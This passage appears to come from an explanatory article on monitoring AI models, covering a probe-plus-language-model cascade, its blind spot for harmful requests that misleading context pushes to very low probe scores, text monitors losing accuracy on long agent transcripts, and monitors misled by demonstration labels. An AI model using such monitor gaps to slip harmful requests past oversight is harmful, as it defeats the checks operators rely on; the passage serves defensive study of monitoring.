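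A second monitor that doesn't read activations protects against some of these problems. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Their system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, raises an alarm for those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model that reads the prompt. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

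This arrangement saves money by sending only cases with intermediate probe scores to the second monitor. If a misleading context makes the probe give a harmful case a very low score, the second monitor never checks it. Also sending the second monitor a random sample of the cases the probe accepts could reveal such errors, at some extra cost.

Monitors that read text can also fail. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven text monitors lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy as agent transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, though both had been almost perfect on short ones. A text monitor that reads the demonstrations might also adopt their labels. To prevent this with the film reviews, the operator could show the monitor only the last review, the model's answer and the ordinary meaning of the labels. The monitor would then judge the answer "Negative" for "The cast is superb" without seeing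 the examples that may have misled the model.
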